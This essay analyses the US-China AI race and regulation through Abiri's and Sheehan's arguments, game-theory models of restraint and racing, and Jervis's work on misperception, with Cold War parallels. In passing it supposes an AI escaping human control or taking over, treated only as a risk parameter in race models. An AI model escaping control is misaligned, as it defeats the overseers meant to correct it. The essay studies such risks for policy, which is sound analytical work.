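In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief behind these episodes that each month gained by moving faster does more for national security than any reduction in risk from oversight. Abiri argues that if every country drops its safeguards to get ahead, none will stay ahead for long and all will face the same dangers.

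The Regulation Sacrifice depends on all three assumptions that Abiri disputes, about lasting leads, lost speed and safety, so refuting any one of them would refute the argument.

**A lasting lead.** On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the gap between the best American and Chinese models fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 during 2024. But scores bunch together as the best models approach the maximum, and the figures end before American companies regained some of their advantage. Abiri has better evidence on why leads erode. The price of running a model of a given quality fell 280-fold in two years, and almost two-thirds of the major models released in 2023 were open.

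Fast copying is also a problem for Abiri's side. If a Chinese company can reproduce an American model within months, American rules can't keep a dangerous ability out of the world for long. Abiri accepts that national rules alone are likely to fall short and calls for international ones, which are the hardest kind to agree on during a race.

Abiri argues that good regulation can save time. The median review of a new drug in the United States fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress reformed the process, and a British program that lets financial companies try out products under supervision cut approval times by 40%. But these examples show only that a regulator can become faster. A ten-month review would still be much longer than the gap between the United States and China in AI, which the Asia Society puts at two to three months. The companies in the British program may also have been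 unusually promising to begin with.

Abiri's Chinese evidence is mixed too. Abiri reports that Baidu's chatbot waited about six months for its security assessment, but also that most leading Chinese models got through within weeks. Both can be true, since officials were learning on the job, but the difference matters to a company planning a launch. Abiri concedes that badly designed rules are expensive, and cites an estimate that America's banking reforms after the financial crisis added over $50 billion a year to banks' costs.

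Abiri expects unregulated AI to help hackers and propagandists first, then people who want to make biological weapons, and perhaps finally to escape human control. Supporters of racing answer that these dangers are why a democracy should develop powerful AI first. Abiri replies that a country can't keep a powerful model to itself, because models leak. The best documented example is LLaMA, but Meta had already shared that model with outside researchers, and companies guard their most valuable models more closely. The reply works better for accidents, because an American model that escapes human control can do damage in America however far behind China is.

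Abiri's claim that the deregulation is mutual has the weakest support. Abiri relies mainly on leaders' speeches and the softened final text of the Interim Measures to show that Beijing also trades safeguards for speed, and admits that this evidence is circumstantial because China's internal debates are hidden. Beijing did soften the rules, but it was also worried about a weak economy, and it kept its content controls. Abiri has a much stronger case that the race argument weakens American rules than that American deregulation has weakened Chinese ones.

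### Does China's record show that rules and competition can coexist?

Sheehan answers the race argument by pointing out that Chinese companies caught up while under heavier rules than their rivals. He thinks it helped that Beijing regulated in a style officials call "small, fast, flexible," issuing narrow rules quickly, revising them often and leaving many details to technical standards that companies helped write.

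Sheehan says that regulation didn't cause China to catch up, and claims only that the two are compatible. That is enough to refute the crudest version of the race argument, in which any serious rule means losing the race.

China's experience with AI rules doesn't show whether the leading country could adopt the same rules without losing its lead. Catching up is easier than leading because a follower can study published research, download open models and learn from other people's mistakes. A few months' delay at launch may matter little to a company that is building on others' advances. American companies have to make those advances themselves, but they also have far more money and computing power to absorb a delay.

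A more serious problem for Sheehan's argument is that China's rules mostly apply to launching public products, not to research. The main exception is the checks on training data. China's experience is therefore weak evidence of what would happen to a country that regulated research itself.

The comparison with China is more useful for some American rules than for others. Trump's testing order dealt with the last weeks before release, when Chinese companies already face a compulsory procedure that takes about two months even in Beijing. It is hard to see how a voluntary testing period of thirty days, or even ninety, would let Chinese companies win the race, although they can offer their models abroad while they wait for approval at home. SB 53 is lighter still, mostly requiring companies to produce documents and report accidents. SB 1047 would have placed safety duties on developers before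 they trained a model. China has no comparable rule, so neither side can use its record to show how much of a burden those duties would have been.

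## When should a belief about a rival's restraint change a state's own choice?

A belief about a rival's restraint matters only if changing it would change what a state does. A government that wants mutual restraint more than victory should watch for signs of restraint abroad. One that wants to win above all else can ignore those signs, and one that fears what happens if both sides race may take them as a chance to speed up.

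### Three small games

Suppose two states each choose between restraining their AI developers and racing, without knowing the other's choice. Let p be our state's estimate of the chance that its rival will choose restraint. The table shows our state's payoff for each outcome, where higher is better. The numbers here and in later examples are illustrative, because nobody has measured what either government would gain or lose.

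| Game | Both restrain | Only the rival restrains | Both race | Only we restrain | Restraint pays when |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assurance game | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | p is above 2/3 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 4 | 5 | 2 | 0 | Never |
| Chicken | 4 | 5 | 0 | 1 | p is below 1/2 |

In the assurance game, each state prefers mutual restraint to every other outcome but would rather race than be the only one to hold back. Suppose the rival holds back with probability p. If our state holds back, it gets 4 when the rival does the same and 0 otherwise, an average of 4p. If it races, it gets 3 when the rival holds back and 2 otherwise, an average of 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Restraint is the better choice when 4p is greater than 2 + p, which means p is above 2/3. Even a state that prefers mutual restraint should therefore race if it thinks the rival is only 60% likely to hold back.

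Suppose the true chance that the rival restrains itself is 0.8, but our state believes it is 0.4. Our state races and averages 2.8, when restraint would have averaged 3.2, so it loses 0.4 through its misperception. A rival with the same payoffs that did restrain itself loses much more, because it gets 0 instead of 4. If the believed chance and the true chance are on the same side of the threshold, the state's mistake doesn't change its choice and so makes no difference to its payoff. For example, if the true chance were 0.6, the state would race whether it believed 0.3 or knew the truth.

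If the payoff for racing against a restrained rival is 5 instead of 3, our state prefers being ahead to mutual restraint, and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Racing averages 2 + 3p, which is more than the 4p from restraint for every p. But if both states race, each gets 2 instead of the 4 it would get if both held back. Correcting our state's beliefs about the rival wouldn't change its choice, because even if it were certain that the rival would hold back, it would get 5 from racing and 4 from restraint.

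This changes if the states play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, as Jervis pointed out in his 1978 essay on the security dilemma. Suppose each state restrains itself until the other races, and then races forever. A state that races first gains 1 point now and loses 2 in every later round, so it has no reason to race first if there is always at least a 1/3 chance of another round. But each state has to notice when the other starts racing, so what it knows about its rival matters again.

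Chicken is named after two drivers who speed toward each other, each hoping that the other will swerve. Here mutual racing is the worst outcome. If p is the probability that the rival shows restraint, restraint averages 1 + 3p and racing averages 5p, so restraint is the better choice only when p is below 1/2. If our state raised p from 0.3 to 0.7 after learning that its rival had adopted strict rules, it should switch from restraint to racing. A campaign to teach Washington about Chinese AI rules would then backfire by giving the United States a reason to race.

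The argument that America should race because China won't restrain itself works only in the assurance game. In the prisoner's dilemma, America should race whatever China does, so the claim about China is unnecessary. In chicken, that claim supports American restraint. People who make the argument therefore imply that they would accept restraint if China did, though some of them probably wouldn't.

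A state can also easily leave mutual restraint out of the comparison. Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memo about building a railway toward the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The memo favored building after considering what would happen if only Britain built one, if only Russia did, and if both did, but it didn't mention the possibility that neither would.

### How much should Chinese rules change the estimate?

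Under Bayes' rule, how far a piece of evidence should shift a belief depends on how much more likely that evidence would be if the belief were true than if it were false.

Suppose an American official thinks there is a 0.4 chance that China is cautious and will restrain its most dangerous AI, and a 0.6 chance that it is reckless about such AI and cares only about censorship. The official then learns that Chinese authorities test chatbots for forbidden content before launch. A cautious China would have such a system with a chance of, say, 0.9. A reckless China that wanted to control speech would have it with a chance of 0.8. The new estimate is

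(0.4 × 0.9) / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.8) = 0.36 / 0.84 ≈ 0.43.

The official has learned something true about China but should barely change the estimate, because both kinds of government would want the filing system.

Binding tests for loss of control would be much stronger evidence of caution. If a cautious China had a 0.5 chance of having such tests and a reckless China only a 0.1 chance, learning that China has them would raise the official's estimate that it is cautious from 0.4 to 0.77. That is above the 2/3 threshold in the assurance game, so the official should switch from racing to restraint.

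China requires the content tests but not the tests for loss of control. The absence of a rule is also evidence, so the table combines both facts, assuming that each kind of government decides on the two rules independently.

| What the official believes about Chinese rules | Estimate, starting from 0.4 | Estimate, starting from 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| China has no AI rules | 0.16 | 0.53 |
| China has content tests but no binding tests for loss of control (correct) | 0.29 | 0.71 |
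| China has both | 0.79 | 0.96 |

A skeptic who learns the facts becomes more pessimistic, moving from 0.4 to 0.29. Wrongly thinking that China has no AI rules would put the skeptic at 0.16 instead, but racing is the better choice at both values. The opposite mistake, thinking that Chinese rules already restrain the most dangerous AI, would lead the skeptic to choose restraint and lose about 1.1 points on average.

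Which mistake about China's AI rules does harm depends on what someone thought of China to begin with. For an optimist who starts at 0.8, wrongly believing that China has no AI rules lowers the estimate from 0.71 to 0.53. This leads them to race instead of showing restraint, with an average loss of about 0.14. Overestimating China's rules wouldn't change the optimist's choice.

People can reasonably disagree about the inputs. Someone who thinks a reckless China would have adopted content tests only half the time would raise their estimate of the chance that China is cautious from 0.4 to 0.55 after learning of the tests. That is a bigger change but still short of 2/3. The example also assumes that a cautious state is certain to restrain itself. In an assurance game, a cautious China would race if it expected America to, so the chance that China restrains itself is lower than the chance that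 it is cautious.

### When restraint is less of a gamble

Jervis thought the fear of being exploited drives the security dilemma more than anything else. In the assurance game, our state is exploited when it alone holds back, which gives it a payoff of 0. If that payoff rises to 1, the threshold for holding back falls from 2/3 to 1/2. A state that can survive being exploited needs less trust in its rival and can often wait to see what the rival does.

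When Americans debated a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb, they disagreed about how dangerous it would be to fall behind. Opponents thought the United States could stay safe even if the Soviet Union got ahead, while supporters expected a catastrophe if the Soviets got the bomb first. The dispute about how long a lead in AI would last matters for the same reason. Someone who expects leads to fade within months can accept American safety rules on weaker evidence of Chinese restraint than someone who expects the winner to dominate forever.

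Jervis also argued that military technology worsens the security dilemma when it makes attacking easier than defending, or when a state cannot tell its rival's offensive weapons from defensive ones.

| | Offense has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive and defensive postures look alike | Most dangerous: a peaceful state has to arm like an aggressor | There is a security dilemma, but both sides may be able to feel safe |
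| They look different | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible; peaceful states get some warning | Safest |

Advanced AI seems to belong in the top row. Heron could use its fictional hacking model to repair hospital computers or to break into them. A foreign government that knew the model existed couldn't tell which Heron intended. Whether AI will help attackers more than defenders is much less certain.

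A rule that makes Heron test its model first threatens nobody, but it doesn't prove peaceful intentions. Jervis warns that aggressors want defenses too, citing the line of forts Hitler built. A state might likewise test its models carefully because it plans to rely on them in a war.

Leaders can also misjudge the technology itself. Before the First World War, European leaders thought attackers had a great advantage, and they armed and mobilized accordingly. Jervis argues that defense was stronger and that Europe could have been in the safest of his four situations if its leaders had understood this. Their mistake made the war more likely even where they judged their rivals correctly.

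His essay gives no numbers for any of this, and he admits that many weapons are hard to classify. The essay is most useful as a guide to what would raise or lower the threshold.

### How a small doubt can start a race

In Jervis's spiral model, conflict grows because each side reads the other's defensive moves as hostile. Jervis thought this happened partly because leaders didn't understand the process. Later theorists asked whether perfectly rational states could also end up in a spiral.

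In a 1997 model by the political scientist Andrew Kydd, some states are greedy and want war, while others only want to be secure. States can't directly see which kind a rival is, but they can learn something from how much it arms at the start. A state that arms can therefore frighten its neighbor even when both reason well, and a state that holds back can build trust if a greedy state would have been unlikely to do the same. Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, point out that a very small chance of greed has no effect in this model, because the other states then have no reason to arm.

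Baliga and Sjöström replaced Kydd's two kinds of state with a continuous range. In their game, two states decide at the same time whether to build a new weapon. Each knows its own cost of building but not the other's, and this cost could be political or moral as well as financial. If only one state builds, it gains a small advantage, and the other suffers a loss bigger than any state's cost of building. Almost every state would prefer that neither state build.

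Suppose the loss is 10, the advantage from building alone is 0.08, and costs are spread evenly between 0 and 8. Only the 1% of states with costs below 0.08 would build no matter what. But the other states now have to consider a 1% chance of losing 10, so those with costs up to about 0.18 build as well, which brings the share to 2.2%. That raises the danger for states with slightly higher costs, and the share rises to 3.8%, then 5.7%. By the fifteenth round of this reasoning, every state builds.

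Each state can reason through these rounds without acting them out, and build at once. An arms race is then certain, even though there was a 99% chance that any given rival would have preferred peace.

Each of these states knows exactly how rare aggressive states are and correctly predicts that its rival will build. So if the United States and China race, that alone doesn't prove that either has a false belief about the other.

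The chain reaction continues only if the share of states with costs below any given level is at least that level divided by the loss. If 99% of states had costs between 6 and 8 and the loss were 10, the reasoning would stop at once, because a 1% chance of that loss wouldn't justify a cost of 6. It also stops if everyone knows what one of the two states wants. A government could therefore help prevent a race by making its own preferences unmistakable, even if it learned nothing new about its rival.

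Talking can also help, even though any state can lie. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, each state announces that it is a dove or a hawk before deciding whether to build weapons. The most aggressive states claim to be doves to catch others unarmed, and ordinary states say the same thing sincerely. Those in between, which mainly want to match their rival, call themselves hawks. Two self-declared hawks trust each other and don't build, while a hawk and a dove both build. Because the in-between states have identified themselves, two ordinary states that both claim to be doves have fewer likely builders to fear and can stay unarmed. If aggressive states are rare enough, talking cuts the chance of an arms race from certainty to almost zero.

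This solution requires the players to understand an odd code in which two hawkish statements lead to peace, and the game has another solution in which everybody ignores the talk. In a prisoner's dilemma, talk doesn't help at all. Trusting a state that only pretends to be dovish can also be disastrous. In 1935 Britain signed a naval accord that limited Germany's fleet to 35% of the size of Britain's, and Hitler later renounced it.

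Baliga and Sjöström assume that distrust causes the race. In the opposing deterrence model, conflict comes from failing to stand firm against a state that really is hostile. Baliga and Sjöström say their work can't settle which account is right. Their result is a reason to take small doubts about China seriously, but it doesn't show that those doubts are unfounded.

### When more information raises the danger

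In several models of technology races, states can be safer when they know less. The best known is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), where several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The probability that the winner's AI causes a disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety level, so a team that wins with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of disaster. Enmity between the teams ranges from 0, if they don't care who wins, to 1, if they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

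For two teams with an enmity of 1 and capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 2, the formulas give no risk of disaster if neither team knows any team's capability, including its own. The risk is 33% if each team knows only its own capability and 42% if both capabilities are public. A leader that sees a rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead, whereas a strong team that knows only its own capability can be careful because it can assume it will probably win.

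The order can change when the teams are less hostile. If enmity falls to 0.5 and capabilities range only from 0 to 0.5, the risk is 78% when each team knows only its own capability and 67% when both capabilities are public. The risk is still lowest, at 50%, when neither team knows either capability.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) thought it unrealistic to assume that the team with the highest score always wins, so their model in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* includes luck and a measure of how decisive a small lead is. In one version of the model, public information is more dangerous than private information only when decisiveness is above 6. When decisiveness is 6, a state that leads by 0.1 wins about 65% of the time. When luck matters more, public information is safer, because states that discover they are far apart compete less and states that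 are close gain little by cutting corners on safety.

The missile race of the 1950s illustrates private information. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages," and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviets would have hundreds by 1959. The United States rushed to build its own. By 1961 it had 40 long-range missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had only 4. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000. The mistake helped start the buildup, which evidently continued after the United States learned the true number.

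Emery-Xu and colleagues give only one historical case for each combination of private or public information and a small or large gap, so the cases illustrate the model but don't really test it. Their example of a high-risk race with public information is the space race, in which America launched its first satellite four months after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. It's hard to say how much danger the hurry added.

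The information in both models is about capability, so neither model implies that people should stay ignorant of a rival's rules. Learning that Chinese officials ask chatbots about Taiwan reveals almost nothing about how close China is to the most powerful AI. A public estimate that Chinese AI is two months behind could do harm in both models if small leads are decisive.

In both models, each state correctly works out how careful its rival will be, but the payoffs that Emery-Xu and colleagues use can show what a mistaken belief would do. If two equally capable states have an enmity of 1, a decisiveness of 4 and correct beliefs about each other's safety, each chooses a safety level of 0.50, and the risk of disaster is 50%.

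If one state wrongly thinks its rival takes no precautions, it cuts its own safety level to 0.32, and the overall risk, which everyone shares, rises to 62%. If it wrongly thinks its rival is perfectly safe, it raises its own level to 0.80. The overall risk then falls to 43%, but the state's chance of winning falls from 50% to 23%, so this mistake mostly hurts the state that makes it.

### Which game is the AI race?

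Researchers disagree about whether the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma, and much of the disagreement comes from how they account for catastrophe. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defines each country's security as its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. A country that pauses alone therefore always loses security, and the race is a prisoner's dilemma. But the formula leaves out the harm from an AI that escapes control. That harm is the main reason to pause, so the prisoner's dilemma follows almost directly from leaving it out.

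*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the think tank RAND, models two countries that each choose normal or accelerated development of AGI. Acceleration improves a country's chance of being first, but if either country accelerates, both face the added danger. Despite its title, the report finds that the race can be either a prisoner's dilemma or a coordination game, which has the same structure as the assurance game.

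Suppose being first is worth 100 and being second is worth 20. If both countries develop AGI at the normal pace, each has a 50% chance of being first. A country that accelerates alone raises its chance to 80%, a gain worth 0.3 × (100 − 20), or 24. If the shared loss is less than 24, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is more, mutual restraint becomes stable.

With these payoffs, the threshold for p is the gain from accelerating alone divided by the shared cost. With a shared cost of 36, restraint is the better choice when p exceeds 24/36, or 2/3, as in the assurance game above. With a shared cost of 48, the threshold falls to 1/2. A government that comes to see AI as more dangerous can therefore choose restraint with less confidence that its rival will do the same.

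A philosophy teacher reaches a similar conclusion in an August 2026 post, *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*. In the post's model, whoever wins the race either controls the AI or loses control of it and dooms everyone. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the game stops being a prisoner's dilemma once the chance of doom is above 10%. If doom is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%. According to the post, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the chance of an AI takeover at 10% or more, so by their own estimates an agreement could be feasible.

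The author notes that fear of losing can't turn this game back into a prisoner's dilemma, but it can raise how much trust a state needs before choosing restraint. Suppose doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and losing is exactly as bad as winning is good. At a 12% chance of doom, restraint is the better choice only if p, the probability that the rival will also show restraint, is above 0.81. At a 20% chance, the threshold falls to 0.44, but it rises to 0.62 if losing is three times as bad as winning is good. The author recognizes that verification and assurance are the hard part.

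If the chance of doom is low and the benefit of winning outweighs the harm of losing, both sides may prefer a race to a mutual pause. The post calls this a deadlock, in which the two sides have no shared interest in restraint that a misperception could undermine.

Abraham and colleagues consider chicken generally unrealistic for AGI. That judgment depends on their assumption that one country accelerating is as dangerous as two, which they suggest others could relax. If the gain stays at 24 but the shared loss is 10 when one country accelerates and 40 when both do, the game becomes chicken: each country does better to accelerate if the other holds back, and to hold back if the other accelerates. News of Chinese restraint would then give America a reason to accelerate.

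Different parts of the same rivalry may also be different games. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of game-theory scenarios for testing AI models, treats capability races as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as an assurance game. This seems sensible, because a government might refuse to limit how powerful its models become under any circumstances but gladly require safety tests before release if its rival did the same. Accurate information about its rival's testing would then help it decide whether to require tests, even if that information couldn't affect its decision about capability limits.

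Companies can face these choices without a foreign rival. In the *Racing to Ruin* (2026) model, firms facing a high risk of disaster would stop if and only if their competitors stopped. When they can't monitor one another well, they end up in a war of attrition, each holding out for the others to quit. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that in a large enough market, firms will race toward AGI even though they expect reaching it to do them more harm than good. American companies might therefore race one another even if everyone understood China well.

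Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, questions whether going fast is in a country's selfish interest. She argues that people can behave as if they are in a race even when the prize isn't worth the speed. A government that raced in that case would be mistaken about the technology, and could correct the mistake without learning anything about its rival.

Most of these models assume that both sides see the same risks and rewards. Abraham and colleagues make this assumption and list it among their model's limitations. Real governments may see the risks differently. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, a government that puts the chance of doom at 20% is in an assurance game, while one that puts it at 5% is in a prisoner's dilemma and will race whatever the other does. The worried government should then race as well, unless it can change the other's mind or make racing less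 attractive. To choose well, Washington would need to know how dangerous Beijing thinks advanced AI is.

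## Why do states misjudge each other's restraint?

Governments infer a rival's restraint from its laws, its leaders' speeches and intelligence, and most of that evidence fits more than one explanation. Jervis proposed fourteen hypotheses about how leaders misread such evidence in a 1968 article, and he discussed the subject at length in his 1976 book, *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*. Several of his ideas help explain how outsiders misread China's AI rules.

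### Four ways to misread a rival

Leaders tend to fit new information into beliefs they already hold. Jervis cites an experiment in which people glimpsed playing cards, including a few in the wrong color, such as a red spade. They took longer to recognize these cards and sometimes mistook them for normal ones. Once they had recognized one, they identified the others much faster.

Someone who expects China to race can keep believing it whether China's AI rules are strict or lenient. When the Cyberspace Administration of China softened its rules on generative AI in 2023, such a person could see proof that Beijing puts speed first. If the agency had kept its strict draft, the same person could have said that the Party would ignore the rules.

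Jervis thought people more easily explain away contradictory facts that arrive bit by bit, because each looks like a minor exception. The European Union put its AI rules into one law, while China issued its rules one at a time, starting with news feeds, so an outsider could dismiss each as a special case. According to a review in The Cove, an Australian Army publication, Jervis's 1976 book argues that people seldom examine their basic beliefs without a shock. DeepSeek's reasoning model shocked people who thought Chinese AI was years behind, but no single event has similarly shaken beliefs about Chinese rules.

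Sticking to a belief despite contrary evidence can be rational. A scientist who gave up a good theory after every odd measurement would make no progress. Jervis points out that Winston Churchill, who was right about Hitler, fitted each new fact into his existing view just as Neville Chamberlain did. Someone who turns out to be right about China may have been no more open-minded than the people who were wrong.

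Leaders also tend to overestimate how united a rival is and how well planned its actions are. They know about the quarrels and accidents behind their own policies but see only the finished version of the rival's. Trump's remark that China has "one vote" is an example. Sheehan calls it a common misconception that Xi Jinping makes every meaningful policy decision. Xi personally canceled the stock market debut of the financial company Ant Group, but as of 2023 Sheehan saw no sign of him managing the AI rules so closely. Many provisions came from academics and think tanks, and the ministries competed for influence.

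China's AI rules place no limits on research, and this was partly deliberate. It would look like a decision to race if a single planner had written all the rules. But the main job of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is controlling online content, and such an agency would probably write rules about content whether or not China meant to race.

A third mistake is to assume that one's own peaceful aims are obvious. In 1907 Thomas Sanderson, a retired head of the British Foreign Office, wrote that to foreigners the British Empire must look like "some huge giant sprawling all over the globe." Few of his countrymen could believe that anyone saw them that way. Similarly, China's AI Safety Governance Framework lists export controls on chips among the risks to AI safety. An American who considers those controls purely defensive may read this as propaganda because they can't imagine that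 the fear is real. Xiao warns in *Beyond the AI Race* that talk of a race encourages policymakers to interpret even precautionary measures as strategic moves.

Finally, leaders can dismiss a rival's limits as forced or fake. Jervis thought that leaders overestimate their own influence when a rival behaves well and blame its motives when it behaves badly. In the 1960s, the political scientist Ole Holsti documented a case of such dismissal. When the Soviet Union cut its army in the mid-1950s, US Secretary of State John Foster Dulles attributed the cuts to economic weakness, so they did not improve his opinion of Soviet intentions.

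An American could attribute a Chinese company's slow, staged release of a model to a shortage of chips. That might be correct, and forced restraint is a poor guide to what a country will do once it has a choice. But an observer who explains every limit this way could never recognize voluntary Chinese restraint. Foreign analysts who call Chinese rules meaningless because the Party can ignore them do much the same by treating the limits as fake.

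Most of these mistakes make a rival look worse than it is, and Jervis thought leaders err in that direction more often. He added that they might still be wise not to correct for this tendency if trusting an enemy would do more harm than an unnecessary arms race.

He also described the opposite mistake, in which states that suddenly discover an important shared interest tend to overestimate how much else they have in common. A Western safety researcher may make this mistake after finding a page about AI escaping human control in a Chinese government document. The standards committee shares the researcher's worry, but the document is voluntary and makes innovation the first priority.

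### What makes Chinese AI rules hard to read

According to Jervis, existing beliefs have the most influence when the evidence is ambiguous. The evidence about Chinese AI rules is often ambiguous or missing.

Some documents reach foreign readers late or never. Sheehan's 2023 table of nine important Chinese policy documents links to full or partial English translations of eight. The ninth, a set of opinions on the ethics of science and technology that the Party and the government issued in March 2022, names AI as one of three areas of particular concern and covers what scientists and developers should do inside their own institutions. It was one of the few documents concerned with research rather than products. An English version of the national standard for testing chatbots appeared six months after the standard took effect. Machine translation has made the lack of a published translation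 much less of an obstacle, but a reader still has to know that a document exists.

Translation can also mislead, because the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. The self-assessment that companies send to the algorithm registry could be translated as a "safety" or "security" report. An American who reads "safety" may think of runaway AI, and is then likely to overestimate how much the rules restrain dangerous AI. One who reads "security" may think of spies and censors, and is then likely to underestimate it.

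Similar confusion over wording has had serious consequences even within one government. On November 27, 1941, Washington warned the American commander in Hawaii, General Walter Short, to expect "hostile action." Washington meant an attack from outside, but Short was worried about local saboteurs and took the phrase to mean sabotage. Ten days later Japan attacked Pearl Harbor. Xiao suggests that American and Chinese experts hold talks on terminology, which would cost very little.

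Enforcement is harder to observe than the rules. The public can't see the full registry entries, the failed applications or the testers' questions. Outsiders can fill these gaps with what they already believe, whether they think the system is strict or a sham.

Doubts about whether any law binds the Chinese Communist Party also lead other states to misjudge China's restraint. No Chinese court can overrule the Party leadership, so even a rule that companies obey might not survive if Xi Jinping wanted it gone.

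### Honest mistakes, convenient ones and exaggeration

A false claim about a rival can be an honest mistake, a mistake that suits the person who makes it, or a deliberate exaggeration. Better evidence can correct an honest mistake, but it won't stop someone from repeating a claim they never believed.

Jervis suspected that wishful thinking was less common than people suppose, because expectations usually influence perception more than desires do. During the Vietnam War, the United States would have liked to believe that North Vietnam was about to negotiate, but it interpreted ambiguous evidence as showing the opposite because that was what it expected.

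He was more worried about organizations that need a threat to justify their work. The CIA would lose its special place in government if secret operations stopped mattering, so he wasn't surprised that it interpreted the world in a way that made them seem necessary. Similarly, a company that wants fewer rules has a reason to see China as reckless, while a researcher who wants support for joint projects with Beijing has a reason to see it as cautious.

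One warning sign of misjudgment is a set of largely unrelated beliefs that all favor the same policy. Jervis noticed that supporters of a nuclear test ban tended to think that fallout was very harmful, that further tests would bring little technical progress, and that a ban would make peace more likely. Opponents tended to disagree on all three points. The equivalent in the AI debate would be believing that China has no AI rules, that safety tests are ruinously expensive, and that a catastrophe is very unlikely. Safety advocates can make the same mistake with the opposite beliefs. Any of these beliefs might be true, but it would be a remarkable coincidence if the evidence on three separate questions always favored the same side.

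Deliberate exaggeration is easiest to spot when people say different things in public and in private. *Under Pressure* (Cerny and Truex, 2024) draws on interviews with more than 50 American foreign policy professionals and a survey of nearly 500 about China. Their views varied, but many described "hawkflation," meaning pressure to sound tougher on China than they were. About a quarter of those surveyed reported professional pressure. According to The Wire China, some people avoided words such as "engagement," and Michael Cerny said the most common result was a change in rhetoric. An official who hears only the exaggerated rhetoric may sincerely believe it.

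### The missile gap

All three kinds of error contributed to the "missile gap," the American belief in the late 1950s that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. The launch of Sputnik in October 1957 showed Americans that the Soviets had a rocket powerful enough to reach the United States. In an August 1958 National Intelligence Estimate, the American intelligence agencies jointly judged that the Soviet Union could have 100 such missiles in 1960 and perhaps 500 by 1961 or 1962.

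US analysts were estimating how many missiles Soviet factories could build. But the first Soviet missile was huge, slow to fuel and easy to attack, so Soviet leaders deployed only a handful while they waited for a better one. In September 1961, after satellites had photographed much of the country, a new estimate of 10 to 25 launchers was still too high, since the Soviets had about four.

The early estimates of Soviet missile numbers were partly honest guesses from thin evidence, but they also suited the Air Force, which would operate most of the new American missiles and gave higher estimates than the Army and Navy. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1960. President Eisenhower doubted that the gap existed, partly because of photographs from U-2 spy planes, but he didn't want to reveal what they showed.

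The deliberate exaggeration came mostly from Moscow. *Strategic Power and Soviet Foreign Policy* (1966), by Arnold Horelick and Myron Rush, describes how Nikita Khrushchev inflated Soviet missile strength to win concessions from the West. His boasts hid the fact that the Soviet Union was building far fewer missiles than it could, so Moscow was partly to blame if the West overlooked its restraint.

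The United States was also well ahead in bombers and nuclear warheads throughout this period, but this evidently didn't reassure it. *The Damocles Delusion*, a study of power and fear in world politics, finds that feeling powerful makes people perceive more threat. Its evidence includes experiments and an analysis of Cold War documents on American foreign policy. If this is right, a lead in AI won't necessarily make Washington any calmer about China.

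### Spiral or deterrence?

Spotting a mistake in hindsight is easier than deciding how to respond to a rival whose aims are uncertain. The spiral model suits a rival that is mostly afraid, while the deterrence model suits one that wants to expand. Glaser (2024) explains in *Fear Factor* that the standard advice is to build up military strength and show resolve against a greedy state, but to take more care with an insecure one because of the security dilemma. Levy (1983) lists both arms races and the failure to prepare for a real attack among the results of misperception in *Misperception and the Causes of War*.

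Jervis noticed that the two camps in the Cold War debate disagreed about the Soviet Union more than about how international politics works. People who thought the Soviet Union was frightened favored the spiral model, and those who thought it was aggressive favored deterrence.

People can easily mistake evidence that fits two theories equally well for support for the one they believe. In April 1940 the British and Norwegians detected German ships heading toward Norway and concluded that they were trying to break out into the Atlantic. The ships' course was equally consistent with an invasion of Norway, which followed. Only a fact that one theory can't explain helps to choose between the two. While Hitler demanded only areas where Germans lived, he might have wanted just to unite all Germans. His seizure of the rest of the Czech lands in March 1939 ruled out that explanation.

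Jervis recommends deciding in advance what evidence would count. For AI, the predictions might look like this.

| If this happened | A mainly fearful China would probably | A mainly expansionist China would probably |
|---|---|---|
| The United States required safety tests for its most powerful models | Adopt similar tests, or at least not speed up | Use the delay to pull ahead |
| The United States tightened its chip controls | Speed up and become more secretive | Become more willing to bargain |
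| China took a clear lead | Feel safe enough to consider limits | Press its advantage |

The table omits buying American chips whenever Washington allows it, because a frightened China and an ambitious China would both do that. Content controls on chatbots also do little to distinguish the two. The first prediction in the table is the most useful, but testing it requires the United States to go first. China could react differently for reasons of its own, such as a weak economy, so one episode wouldn't settle the question. States can also be both frightened and ambitious.

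People may lean toward the deterrence model before they look at any evidence. In *Shooting from the Hip*, Brian Rathbun, Caleb Pomeroy and Joshua Kertzer argue that standing firm is the intuitive response to a rival, while careful thought tends to favor diplomacy. They support this with an experiment that put people under time pressure, a survey of thinking styles, the writings of American Cold War officials and a case study of Ronald Reagan. A rushed official is therefore more likely to believe in the deterrence model, whether or not it is correct.

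### What Chinese and American respondents thought

Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Kai Quek tested directly for security dilemma thinking with parallel survey experiments on the public in China and the United States. In *Perceiving a Competitor*, a study for the US Army War College, Abbe (2026) reports that the three researchers collected the data in 2016 and used two conflict scenarios, one in the South China Sea and one in Hawaii.

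Respondents in both China and the United States thought their own country was acting defensively and the other offensively. The pattern was stronger in China, where respondents judged American intentions far more harshly than Americans judged Chinese ones.

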